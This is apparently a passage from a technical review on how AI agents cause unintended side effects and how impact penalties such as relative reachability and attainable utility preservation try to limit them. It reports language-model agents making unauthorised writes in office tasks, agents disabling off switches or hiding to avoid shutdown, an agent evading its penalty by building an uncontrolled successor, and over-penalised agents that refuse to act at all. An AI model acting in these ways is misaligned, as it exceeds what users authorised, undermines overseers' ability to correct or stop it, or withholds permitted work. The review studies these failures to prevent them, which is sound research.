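A standard example in research on causation has the same structure as the robot with two faults. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns down. In one version, either fire alone would have been enough, so removing the lightning would not save the forest. Earlier versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition count the lightning and the match each as a cause, but under the modified definition only the two together are a cause, and each is part of it. Likewise, if a robot's reward omits the vase and its camera misses it, the modified definition treats the two faults together as the cause and each fault as part of it.

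One can still divide the responsibility. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies a rule from Halpern that gives each of two such causes a responsibility of 1/2. The same rule would give each component of the robot in the last row 1/3. The number is a reasonable way to share blame, but it is not the share of breakages that one repair would prevent, which is zero.

In the other version of the forest fire, the forest burns only if both fires start, so preventing either one saves it. Faulty components can combine in the same way if each is only partly wrong. Suppose the reward subtracts 3 for a broken vase instead of 5, and the robot estimates the chance of breaking it at 0.6 instead of 1. The direct path is worth 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 4.2, so the robot takes it. Correcting either the reward or the belief lowers that value to 3, which saves the vase. An engineer who stops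 after the first successful repair will therefore blame whichever component they fixed first.

In practice, too, one failure can have several sufficient repairs. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a replacement test on teams of language-model agents that had failed at a task. The failures were wrong or missing answers, not side effects. Earlier work had asked a model to read the record of a failed run and name the "decisive error", the step at which a correct action would have led to success. *DoVer* treats the model's answer as a guess and tests it by editing the suspected instruction or plan, keeping everything before it, and running the agents again from there. With these edits, 18% of the failed runs succeeded in one set of tasks and 28% in another. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each make the same run succeed.

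People who read only the record of a run have trouble agreeing on which error was decisive. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 runs that human annotators had labelled and considered the labels uncertain in 14. GPT-5 picked the labelled step in 7% of those 14 runs and in 53% of the other 15. Rerunning with an edit confirmed or refuted only 30–60% of the guesses, because a failed rerun counts against a guess only if the agents carried out the edit.

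If no correct component exists yet to swap in, a person can sometimes stand in for it. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) had people simulate fixes to the parts of an automatic image-captioning system, then measured how much the captions improved. They did this because errors in one part can grow or disappear as they pass through the others, which makes it hard to tell which part is at fault. In the vase room, a person could tell the agent where the vase is, which would test the camera without building a new one.

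All of this assumes that the agent has replaceable parts. A Q-learning agent has only its table of estimated rewards, with no separate model to replace. One can change the reward and retrain the agent, but retraining may alter much else that it learned. Someone who has only the finished agent can observe its behavior.

### What behaviour leaves open

If the robot expects to lose reward w when the vase breaks, and believes the direct path will break it with probability p, it takes that path whenever wp is below 2, the reward it would lose by taking the detour. Taking the direct path therefore shows only that wp is below 2. The robot may not care about the vase, or it may care a great deal but believe the vase won't break.

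Watching the robot in more rooms can reveal the product wp, but not w and p separately. If the detour takes k extra steps, the robot goes direct when wp < k, so an observer who tries many values of k can work out wp exactly. Suppose it is 0.5. A robot that loses 5 for a broken vase and puts the chance of breaking it at 0.1 will then behave the same, for every k, as one that loses only 0.5 and puts the chance at 1.

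Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result about inferring people's goals from their actions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner", which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases and false beliefs. Even an observer who knows the whole policy cannot recover the pair, because for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy is enough to prove this.

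The natural reply is that such planners are absurd and that one should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and find that this preference favours the absurd explanations. Three of them are always close to the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and just follows the policy.
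- The person gets a reward for each action the policy prescribes, and takes the action with the most immediate reward.
- The person is penalised for each of those actions and always picks the worst one available.

A realistic account of someone's aims and errors takes a longer program because it must record how strong each bias is. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely changes the program's length, so "she protects the vase and is good at it" is about as simple as "she wants it broken and always fails". Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which we cannot get from the observations.

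An engineer often knows that some of those assumptions hold for an artificial agent. Whoever wrote the learning algorithm knows that it searches for high reward, and may also have the reward function. This knowledge rules out the robot that is rewarded for breaking the vase but always fails to break it. It doesn't separate w from p when either is unknown, which is the case that matters here.

Methods that infer rewards from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, have to get around this by assuming how an agent's reward leads to its policy, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. They usually assume that the agent understands its environment and acts nearly optimally. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) considers people who act sensibly on wrong beliefs about what their actions do, which leads the usual methods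 to infer the wrong reward. Applied to the robot that thinks porcelain is sturdy, these methods would infer that it does not care about vases. The 2018 paper proposes learning the person's beliefs about the environment separately before inferring the reward.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an agent's behaviour somewhere new can be unpredictable even when the observer knows its reward and the agent predicts the effects of its own actions perfectly. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects patients' blood pressure and health. It now meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models agree on everything the system has seen but differ on these new patients. In one model, they do well 80% of the time on treatment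 1 and 20% on treatment 0. In the other, they do well 40% of the time on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0. The system may have learned either model, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

Behaviour narrows the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues derive limits on how much better an agent can believe one action is than another. These limits tighten if the agent has mastered several environments that differ in known ways. They vanish if the observer knows nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the one in the data.

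The same paper examines what an agent believes about the harm it does, where harm means that someone would have been better off if the agent had acted differently. The agent's behaviour only narrows this belief to a range. In the example where deliveries succeed equally often with the side door open or closed, the agent may believe that the open door ruins anywhere from none to 30% of them.

### Changing what the agent meets

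An experimenter can learn more by rearranging the environment than by watching. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained two agents to fetch a pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained only in mazes where the floor (grass or sand) always matched the side the pill was on. Agent B trained with every combination of floor and pill position. When the floor and the pill matched, both agents went to the pill at least 98% of the time. The experimenters then moved the pill at random without changing the floor.

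| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the pill on the left when floor and pill match | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Finds the pill on the left after someone sets its position | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Finds the pill on the right after someone sets its position | 0.473 | 0.996 |

Agent A had been following the floor. When the experimenters set the floor type instead, A's choice of side followed the floor about 99% of the time, while B's did so close to half the time. No number of ordinary runs would have shown this, because in those runs the floor type always matched the pill's side.

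In the vase room, two changes are enough to identify a robot's fault if it has only one. The first is putting the vase on a stand, where the camera can see it. The second is letting the robot break some cheap vases on the floor and keep learning from the rewards that follow.

| What is wrong with the robot | Vase raised into view | Robot breaks cheap vases and learns |
|---|---|---|
| Reward omits the vase | still goes direct | still goes direct |
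| Camera misses the vase | takes the detour | still goes direct |
| Model underestimates breakage | still goes direct | takes the detour |

The robot with the bad camera learns nothing useful from the broken vases, since it already had the right probability, 0.2, and the direct path is still worth 5. If neither change alone makes the robot take the detour, the experimenter can make both. If it then takes the detour, it had both a bad camera and a bad model. If it still goes direct, its reward must be at fault, though it may also have had the other faults.

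These tests have drawbacks that a simulation can reduce but not always remove. The robot has to keep learning, which many deployed agents don't do, and the vases cost money. The experimenter also has to think of the right thing to change. Déletang and colleagues point out that moving the pill shows that agent A isn't following it, but that finding out what A follows instead can be much harder.

### Capability and damage in SafeLife

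Experimenters can also build an environment in which they know one of the causes from the start. SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, is a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in a grid is alive or dead. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. An agent walks around the grid and creates or destroys cells next to it. One new cell beside a stable pattern can destroy the pattern several steps later.

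Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, gave agents the task of filling marked positions with living cells and then walking to an exit. The boards also contained green living cells that the agents were meant to leave alone, but the reward did not depend on them. Any damage to the green cells therefore involved an underspecified reward. The agents could see the whole board, so a hidden part of it could not explain the damage.

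Burden and colleagues measured damage by simulating the board for another 1,000 steps after the agent stopped and comparing this with a simulation without the agent. They calculated how often each position held a green cell in each simulation, then how much they would have to move around to turn one pattern into the other. They divided this by the amount of green in the untouched board, so the score is 0 if the agent disturbed nothing and 1 if it destroyed everything. Destroying four of seven stable cells scores 4/7, and an agent that makes green cells multiply can score above 1.

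The study compared deep Q-networks (DQN), proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy directly in small steps, and an agent that picks actions at random. It tested each on 13,000 boards across 13 difficulty levels.

| Agent | Training steps | Completed the task | Side-effect score | Share of board explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 million | 4% | 0.23 | 7% |
| DQN | 10 million | 10% | 0.27 | 11% |
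| DQN | 30 million | 30% | 0.25 | 12% |
| PPO | 5 million | 68% | 0.32 | 21% |
| PPO | 10 million | 68% | 0.24 | 13% |
| PPO | 30 million | 71% | 0.24 | 15% |
| Random | none | 10% | 0.69 | 35% |

More training made the agents much better at the task without making them clearly safer. The DQN with the least training did the least damage, but it hardly went anywhere and completed even fewer tasks than the random agent. The best PPO agent did almost as little damage while completing 71% of the tasks. A low side-effect score therefore means little without the task results.

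The random agent does not fit any row of the table of eight robots. Its actions do not depend on its reward, its observations or a model, so correcting all three would leave it just as destructive. The table assumes that the robot picks the action it judges best. An agent early in its training does not do this reliably, so some of its damage comes from clumsiness. This would explain why the trained agents, which wandered less, destroyed much less than the random one even though no reward ever protected the green cells.

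In PPO's episodes, damage was low when the agent earned almost nothing, peaked at about 0.4 of the possible reward, and then fell slowly as the reward approached its maximum. Burden and colleagues suggest that an agent does most damage when it only partly knows what to do. This is plausible, but the difficulty of the board could produce part of the pattern even if skill made no difference, because an easy board offers a quick route to full reward and may contain few green cells to damage. Differences between boards also confound the relation between exploration and damage, since the episodes in which agents explored more than half the board were mostly on small boards without green cells.

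There is little evidence about the effect of the environment's size. Burden and colleagues conclude that size and complexity, relative to the agent's ability, matter a great deal, but twelve of their levels use 15 × 15 boards. The only smaller board, 10 × 10, is in the easiest level, which also has different numbers of green cells and marked positions. Isolating the effect of size would require enlarging the board while keeping the proportions of green cells and marked positions fixed.

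Researchers can run a replacement test on the reward in SafeLife by adding a penalty for changes to the board, and they have tried this with attainable utility preservation. The test requires new training because an agent whose reward never depended on green cells had no reason to learn what destroys them. Correcting the reward without retraining might therefore reveal a faulty model.

### Unauthorised writes in office work

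Language-model agents doing office work also take actions nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 simulated office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the writes the user authorised. A program replays the agent's writes, checks whether the goal was met, and flags any write not on the list, except for marking a message as read. In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the eleven models tested answered the email and also added a comment to an internal ticket about the same fault.

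The models made unauthorised writes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure includes runs on ambiguous requests, such as forwarding Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there are two. The benchmark sets no goal for these requests and counts every run on them as having met it. The agent should ask which email the user means, and any write before that is a violation. Ambiguous requests account for 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal but included an unauthorised write. On the remaining tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included one. Those writes are unnecessary side effects in the sense used here, because the authorised writes were enough to meet the goal.

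The rate of unauthorised writes was 38.8% on ambiguous requests and 8.4% on the rest. It also varied with how the records were connected. The last column of the table below comes from subtracting the ambiguous runs from the published totals.

| How the records are connected | All tasks | Ambiguous requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked within one tool, such as a recurring meeting | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
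| Linked across tools, such as an email and a ticket | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |
| Outside recipients within reach | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Mostly separate | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |

Agents made twice as many unauthorised writes overall when records were linked, but the whole difference comes from ambiguous requests. The paper calls the relationship between record structure and unauthorised writes an association. The ambiguous requests also come from only 11 templates, so a few unusual templates could account for much of the difference.

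Hidden state cannot explain most of these writes. The models received the complete initial state of all three tools with the request, unlike the agents that repeated a write because they could not tell whether the first had gone through. They lacked information about which email the user meant, but they could have asked for it, and they were instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous.

A wrong causal model is also an unlikely explanation for many of the cases. Adding a comment to a ticket does exactly what an agent would expect. The mistake in the complaint task is about what the user wanted, so it is closer to an incomplete reward, because the request mentioned a reply but not tickets. The models differed widely in how they handled that omission. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often, in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but made unauthorised writes in 7.5% and 23.9%.

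Newer models have appeared since, and the ranking of the eleven may not hold on other tests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. SABENCH also measures whether actions were authorised, not how much harm they did, so a stray internal comment counts as much as an email to the wrong customer. About half the runs with violations, though, included a write that outsiders could see. Three people judged 106 of the writes without knowing the program's verdict. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those.

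One experiment in the paper comes close to a replacement test. It changed only the instructions, which now told three models to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside or to anything the user had not named. On 115 of the riskier tasks, unauthorised writes fell from 18.3% to 5.2% of runs for GPT-5.4, from 25.2% to 12.2% for Kimi K2.5 and from 24.3% to 7.0% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The records and tools were the same as before, so the models already had what they needed to avoid most of the violations. But they met the goal less often, by 13 to 17 percentage points. The new instructions may have made the models more cautious everywhere, whatever had caused the violations, as an oversized penalty does to a robot that cannot see the vase.

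## Measuring how much an agent has changed

A penalty for broken vases protects only vases, whereas an impact measure puts a price on change in general. Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward for each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

The first term is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The second compares the next state, sₜ₊₁, with a baseline state s′ₜ₊₁, such as the one the environment would have reached if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d is the distance between the two states, and the weight β (often written λ) converts that distance into units of reward. According to Lindner and colleagues, most proposals in the literature fit this form.

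A designer could instead forbid the agent to change things, but a ban would also rule out changes that are worth making. An agent that must always be able to restore the starting state could never make an omelette, however much reward it brought. With a penalty, the agent breaks the eggs if the omelette earns more than βd. The weight β also determines which side effects the agent avoids. If the alternative changes nothing, the agent avoids a change of size d whenever doing so reduces task reward by less than βd. The threshold βd therefore serves as ε, the loss on the task that people are willing to accept.

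### Counting changed features

The simplest deviation measure counts the features of the environment that differ from the baseline. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) tried this in *SafeLife 1.0*, on grids of living and dead cells. The agent lost λ points of reward for each cell that changed from its initial value and got them back if it restored the cell. Cells that contained the agent or its goals did not count. On boards where nothing changed by itself, λ = 1 gave a reasonable balance between finishing the task and sparing the green cells, although agents still did a lot of damage. With larger values of λ, they tended to do nothing.

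Because of the refund, the agent pays only for changes that remain at the end. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a more general version by Griffin and colleagues, in which the penalty at each step is

γ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ; s′ₜ).

In the usual discounted sum of these penalties, each intermediate deviation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the deviation is zero at the start, only the discounted deviation of the final state remains. A robot that moves a chair out of its way and later puts it back therefore receives a total penalty of zero.

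Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a much longer list of features in 2017. It would contain billions of items, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. In Naiff and Goel's formal version, φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s, and the measure is

E[maxᵢ |φᵢ(sₜ) − φᵢ(s′ₜ)|],

the expected size of the largest difference. Taking the maximum makes the number of changed features irrelevant. If each vase has its own feature, breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Adding up the differences would avoid this.

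Neither version measures whether the agent can undo a change. Pushing a crate one square across an open floor changes two cells, and so does pushing it into a corner that the agent can never get it out of.

### Unreachability

Another approach is to ask how easily the agent could get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ],

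where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. The unreachability measure is then

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ).

With γᵣ = 0.99, an agent that can return to the baseline in two steps has a reachability of 0.98 and receives a penalty of 0.02. With γᵣ = 1, the number of steps does not matter, and R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching the baseline. Breaking the vase then incurs the full penalty of 1, because the robot cannot repair it.

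The measure cannot exceed 1, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases at once is the same as for breaking one. If the baseline also stays fixed, a robot cook can never return to it after breaking its first egg, and it could then wreck the kitchen without any further penalty.

### Relative reachability

To make larger losses cost more, Krakovna and colleagues consider every state the agent might want to reach, instead of the baseline alone. Their relative reachability measure is

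d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. Each term compares how reachable state s is from the baseline and from the agent's actual state. The maximum discards gains, so the measure is the average loss of reachability.

Suppose the robot in the vase room can stand in 10 positions and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 20 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 20. Once it breaks, the robot can reach only the 10 states with a broken vase. Without discounting, the reachability of the other 10 falls from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. If the robot pays this once, when the vase breaks, the direct path is worth

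6 − 0.5β,

and the detour is worth 4, because the robot can always walk back. The robot takes the detour once β exceeds 4, although its task reward has no term for the vase.

The measure only weakly distinguishes one broken vase from many. With two vases, there are 40 states. Breaking one vase makes 20 of these states unreachable, and breaking both makes 30 unreachable, so the penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Each further broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. With β = 5, breaking the first vase reduces the robot's reward by 2.5, and breaking the tenth reduces it by a further 0.005.

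The result also depends on how the designer describes the room. Suppose the robot can carry the unbroken vase to any of 10 places, and the description records where it is. The vase then has 11 possible conditions, 10 unbroken and 1 broken, and breaking it puts 10/11 of the states out of reach. The penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and a weight of 2.2 is enough to protect the vase, although the owners value it no more than before.

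A related quantity, empowerment, measures how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. Krakovna and colleagues explain that penalising a loss of empowerment would miss some side effects. An agent that destroys a dish of sushi and puts a vase in its place may have as much control as before, because it has lost one option and gained another. Relative reachability counts only the lost option.

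The exact calculation covers every pair of states. The vase room has 400 pairs, but a room with 30 on-off features has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. In their small test worlds, Krakovna and colleagues had the agent base its estimates on the transitions it had seen, on the assumption that each action always has the same result. For larger worlds, they suggest using a set of representative states. They also note that the measure ignores any reward lost in reaching a state, so a state one step away counts as easily reachable even if that step would bring a large loss.

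### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂, and so on, which the agent does not pursue but must remain able to pursue. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could earn under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. Turner and colleagues call this the attainable utility. The penalty for action a compares it with doing nothing, written ∅:

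Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so they divide it by

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The agent then maximises R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where R is the task reward.

Suppose the robot is standing next to the intact vase and the discount factor is 0.9. One auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that begins with the vase intact, and the other is 1 for every step that begins with it broken.

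| Auxiliary reward | Attainable if the robot does nothing now | Attainable if it breaks the vase now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step with a whole vase | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 per step with a broken vase | 8.1 | 9 | 0.9 |

The penalty is 9.9 and the scale is 18.1, so breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward by 0.55λ. The two auxiliary rewards are exact opposites, but they don't cancel out because the agent can still break a whole vase a step later and can never restore a broken one.

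The penalty includes the 0.9, which is a gain in ability. Turner and colleagues count gains because a correct goal is useless if nobody can install it. An agent that hides to avoid being switched off can earn more under almost every reward function than one that has been switched off, so penalising only losses would not discourage hiding. In tests by both groups, agents penalised only for losses disabled an off switch. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can hinder an agent that is supposed to improve something.

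None of the auxiliary rewards has to be the correct one. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal is usually correlated with the ability to achieve others. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean factory floor. They tested this in small grid worlds, using auxiliary reward functions that gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. In the world where the agent could push a crate into a corner, five of these functions were enough to discourage the side effect. If attainable utilities were unrelated, the designer would probably need an enormous number of random functions before one happened to do so.

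### The value-difference family

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation have the same structure. Krakovna and colleagues call measures of this kind value-difference measures and write them as

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = Σₓ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′ₜ) − Vₓ(sₜ)).

Here x is a source of value, Vₓ(s) is the value of state s according to that source, wₓ is that source's weight, and f turns a difference in value into a penalty.

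| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of value x | Every state | The auxiliary reward functions |
| Vₓ(s) | Reachability of x from s | Most reward the agent can earn under x from s |
| wₓ | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of reward functions |
| f(difference) | The loss, or 0 if there is a gain | The absolute difference |

The designer can choose each row separately, for example by applying the absolute difference to reachability. Reachability is a kind of attainable reward, because it is what an agent could earn if it received 1 for arriving at a certain state and nothing otherwise. Attainable utility preservation therefore includes relative reachability as a special case if the agent can collect each such reward only once. In gridworld tests that combined the measures with several baselines, the two measures mostly succeeded and failed in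 the same cases.

### Attainable utility in SafeLife

The first tests of attainable utility preservation used worlds with a few dozen states, where an agent can store its estimates in a table. A SafeLife board has billions of possible states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted the method by replacing the tables with neural networks and the random reward for every state with a single learned one. Training took 5 million steps on most tasks:

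1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, then learned to reduce each view of the board to one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
2. For 1 million steps, a second network learned how much of this auxiliary reward the agent could obtain after each action.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned the task with the penalty in place, while λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

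Nobody chose the auxiliary reward for its meaning. It was whatever number best helped the autoencoder to reconstruct the images.

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, but had no penalty. A third agent was penalized for every cell that differed from its initial state. They scored side effects only by the disturbance to green cells.

| Task | Side effects with attainable utility preservation, as a share of PPO's | Its reward compared with PPO's | Agent penalised for changed cells |
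|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 28% | higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about equal | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | Usually no reward at all |

The penalty on changed cells did well in the first three tasks partly because nothing on those boards changed by itself. The total number of changed cells was therefore close to the number of disturbed green cells, which was used to grade the agents. In the last task, new cells kept appearing, and the agent lost reward for changes it had not made.

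Attainable utility preservation earned more reward than the changed-cell penalty, probably because it charges little for changes the agent can reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from one state to another and back with certainty, in at most k steps each way, then for any reward function between 0 and 1 the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

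With γ = 0.9 and k = 1, the bound is 1, whereas an irreversible change can make a difference of up to 10. The agent could therefore push crates around while incurring only a small penalty, unlike the agent with the other penalty.

These results from 2020 were not always as good as the best figures. When Turner and colleagues varied the settings on the first task, their method with its default settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28% as many. They report that performance was sensitive to which boards were randomly generated. They also tested the agents on the same boards used for training, usually eight, and side effects tended to increase with more boards. Even so, for every number of boards they tried, the worst version of their method caused fewer side effects than PPO.

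Another version computed the auxiliary reward from a random projection of the image instead of using an autoencoder. It cut side effects by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells but had little effect on them in the other tasks. The weak results may mean that an arbitrary reward is not enough, but the listed settings also give this version a much smaller penalty weight, and its auxiliary reward may have been on a different scale.

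SafeLife has remained a testing ground for other methods, including *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020).

### Changes that people want or do not mind

An impact measure can be accurate about how much has changed and still mislead an agent about what matters. For example, the chemical plant's controller preferred a little toxic waste to a lot of oxygen. Lindner and colleagues add that if the controller found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage this.

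Naiff and Goel repeat a more extreme example from Armstrong. An AI calculates that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would count as trivial by comparison.

Designers can respond by weighting the changes. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in relative reachability, and an agent could learn these weights from human feedback. Lindner and colleagues note that the choice of value functions in the value-difference family can also reflect which effects people care about, although a designer can get these functions wrong too.

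Naiff and Goel reply that it may be easier to learn what people consider a large change than what they consider good. People who disagree about whether an invasion is justified still agree that it has a large impact. The agent can also use rough substitutes for what people value. Few people value the moon for its own sake, but a measure that forbids removing it would protect the many things that depend on it. If people disagree about an action's impact, the agent can treat it as high if anyone does.

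This argument is convincing for invasions but less so for household damage, where people disagree about whether a scratched table matters at all. Deferring to whoever objects most would also stop an agent that serves many people from doing much. An alternative is to penalise harm directly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces deviation with a harm rate, which compares an action with a reference action. A harmless change then incurs no penalty, but someone has to define a good outcome.

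### Which abilities to preserve

The SafeLife results complicate the case for random auxiliary rewards. In the small worlds of *Conservative Agency*, more auxiliary rewards meant fewer side effects. In SafeLife, using one auxiliary reward worked well, but using four or eight worked poorly, and Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference. In their later tests with a corrected reward, the penalty gave no advantage on random goals in one of the two worlds. This suggests that preserving some abilities does not always preserve the one that turns out to matter.

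Turner and colleagues propose using goals related to the agent's work. A factory robot could first learn to handle vases, then to clean, then to make parts with the equipment. When it is then given a more ambitious task, the auxiliary values would come from what it has already learned, and it would be penalized for disturbing anything that affected those earlier jobs. The designer would still have to think of the right jobs.

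Both measures also consider only what the agent itself can do, a limitation that the robot with the screwdriver illustrated. A more capable agent can also receive a smaller penalty for the same damage. If the robot in the vase room could buy an identical vase, all 20 states would remain reachable after a breakage, and undiscounted relative reachability would give no penalty, even though the owners might not accept the replacement if the original was a gift.

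A penalty on gains in ability may fail to keep an agent from becoming too powerful. Naiff and Goel summarise an argument by Armstrong that the agent could build a second agent which it does not control. The second agent's abilities would not count as the first one's, so they could grow without a penalty. A measure that penalises only losses does not have this loophole, but it does not discourage the agent from gaining power, and a powerful agent can do a lot of damage while keeping all its options. Feature counts avoid the difficulty because they describe the world rather than the agent's abilities, but they do not distinguish irreversible changes from reversible ones.

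### Choosing the weight

The agent causes the side effects anyway if the weight is too small, and does nothing if it is too large. In the vase room, every β above 4 works, because the detour has no lasting effects. Suppose instead that the robot can take the detour only by pushing a heavy chair into a corner, that it cannot pull the chair out again, and that this causes a deviation of x. The detour is now worth 4 − xβ, the direct path is still worth 6 − 0.5β, and staying put is worth 0.

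| Deviation on the detour (x) | Weights for which the robot takes the detour |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 4 |
| 0.1 | 5 to 40 |
| 0.3 | 10 to 13.3 |
| 0.35 | none |

In the last case, the robot takes the direct path if the weight is below 12 and stays put if it is above 12. No weight makes it take the detour, even if the owners would gladly move the chair back.

The common advice to start with a very large weight and lower it until the agent does something useful can skip the weights that are both safe and useful. With x = 0.3, halving the weight from 16 to 8 takes the robot from not moving to breaking the vase. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about any fixed step size and cite Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that the range of useful weights can be very small. Naiff and Goel add that a designer may not notice when the agent has left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term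 effects that the designer does not.

An error in the agent's world model also shifts the range. If the robot believes that a collision breaks the vase with probability 0.1, its expected penalty is only 0.05β. β must then exceed 40 instead of 4, even when the detour has no lasting effects.

Choosing a penalty's weight is harder than published experiments make it look. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each environment and kept the one with the best average performance. They measured performance with a function that included the side effect and was hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a function could use it as the reward and would not need an impact measure. Turner and colleagues chose their settings in a better way in SafeLife, tuning them on one task and keeping most of them for the other three.

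Several authors have tried to interpret the penalty's weight. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues treat it loosely as the designer's degree of belief that the reward is wrong, and their later work on delayed correction ties it to the odds that a correction will arrive. Lindner and colleagues suggest interpreting it through a cap on the agent's total impact. For a suitable weight, the penalised agent behaves like one that maximises reward while staying below some cap, which may be easier for a designer to state. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply the penalty to language-model agents and adjust its weight during use, according to how often the agent causes bad outcomes.

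### Agents too cautious to be useful

A penalty without a task reward gives an agent no reason to act. *RLVP* (2026) penalises violations that a program can check and does not use an impact measure. It reports that training on this penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run. It therefore uses the outcome reward as the main learning signal and the penalty only to shape how the agent achieves the outcome.

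Even when the agent has a task reward, there can be only a narrow range of penalty weights that are large enough to prevent side effects but small enough to let it act. In *Conservative Agency*, the agent earned 1 for reaching its goal, which also ended the episode. The measure counted this as losing all ability to earn the auxiliary rewards, so the penalty equalled the scale it was divided by, and finishing was worth 1 − λ. For any λ above 1, the agent never finished. In SafeLife, the agent became more conservative when the final penalty weight was 0.5, and with still larger weights it stopped moving. Wainwright and Eckersley found that on boards where the agent only had to reach the exit, even mild penalties on changed cells almost completely prevented it from getting there and made it no safer.

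Penalising side effects can sometimes improve performance. In SafeLife, the agent with attainable utility preservation earned more reward than plain PPO in two of the four tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped guide the agent's training. A perfectly optimised agent could not benefit from this, because adding a penalty cannot raise the task reward of the best policy.

Better predictions can make the problem worse, because almost any action has enormous consequences if one follows them far enough. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could affect the weather, or delay someone's conception by a few seconds and so change who is born. An agent with a crude model foresees none of this, but one with a very good model might find that every available action has a huge impact. Naiff and Goel therefore want measures to count only effects that are to some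 extent predictable. Describing the world with coarser features would also help, although Lindner and colleagues object that a storm would still show up in any reasonable description. Lindner and colleagues also reject limiting what the agent can predict, because it needs those predictions to avoid side effects.

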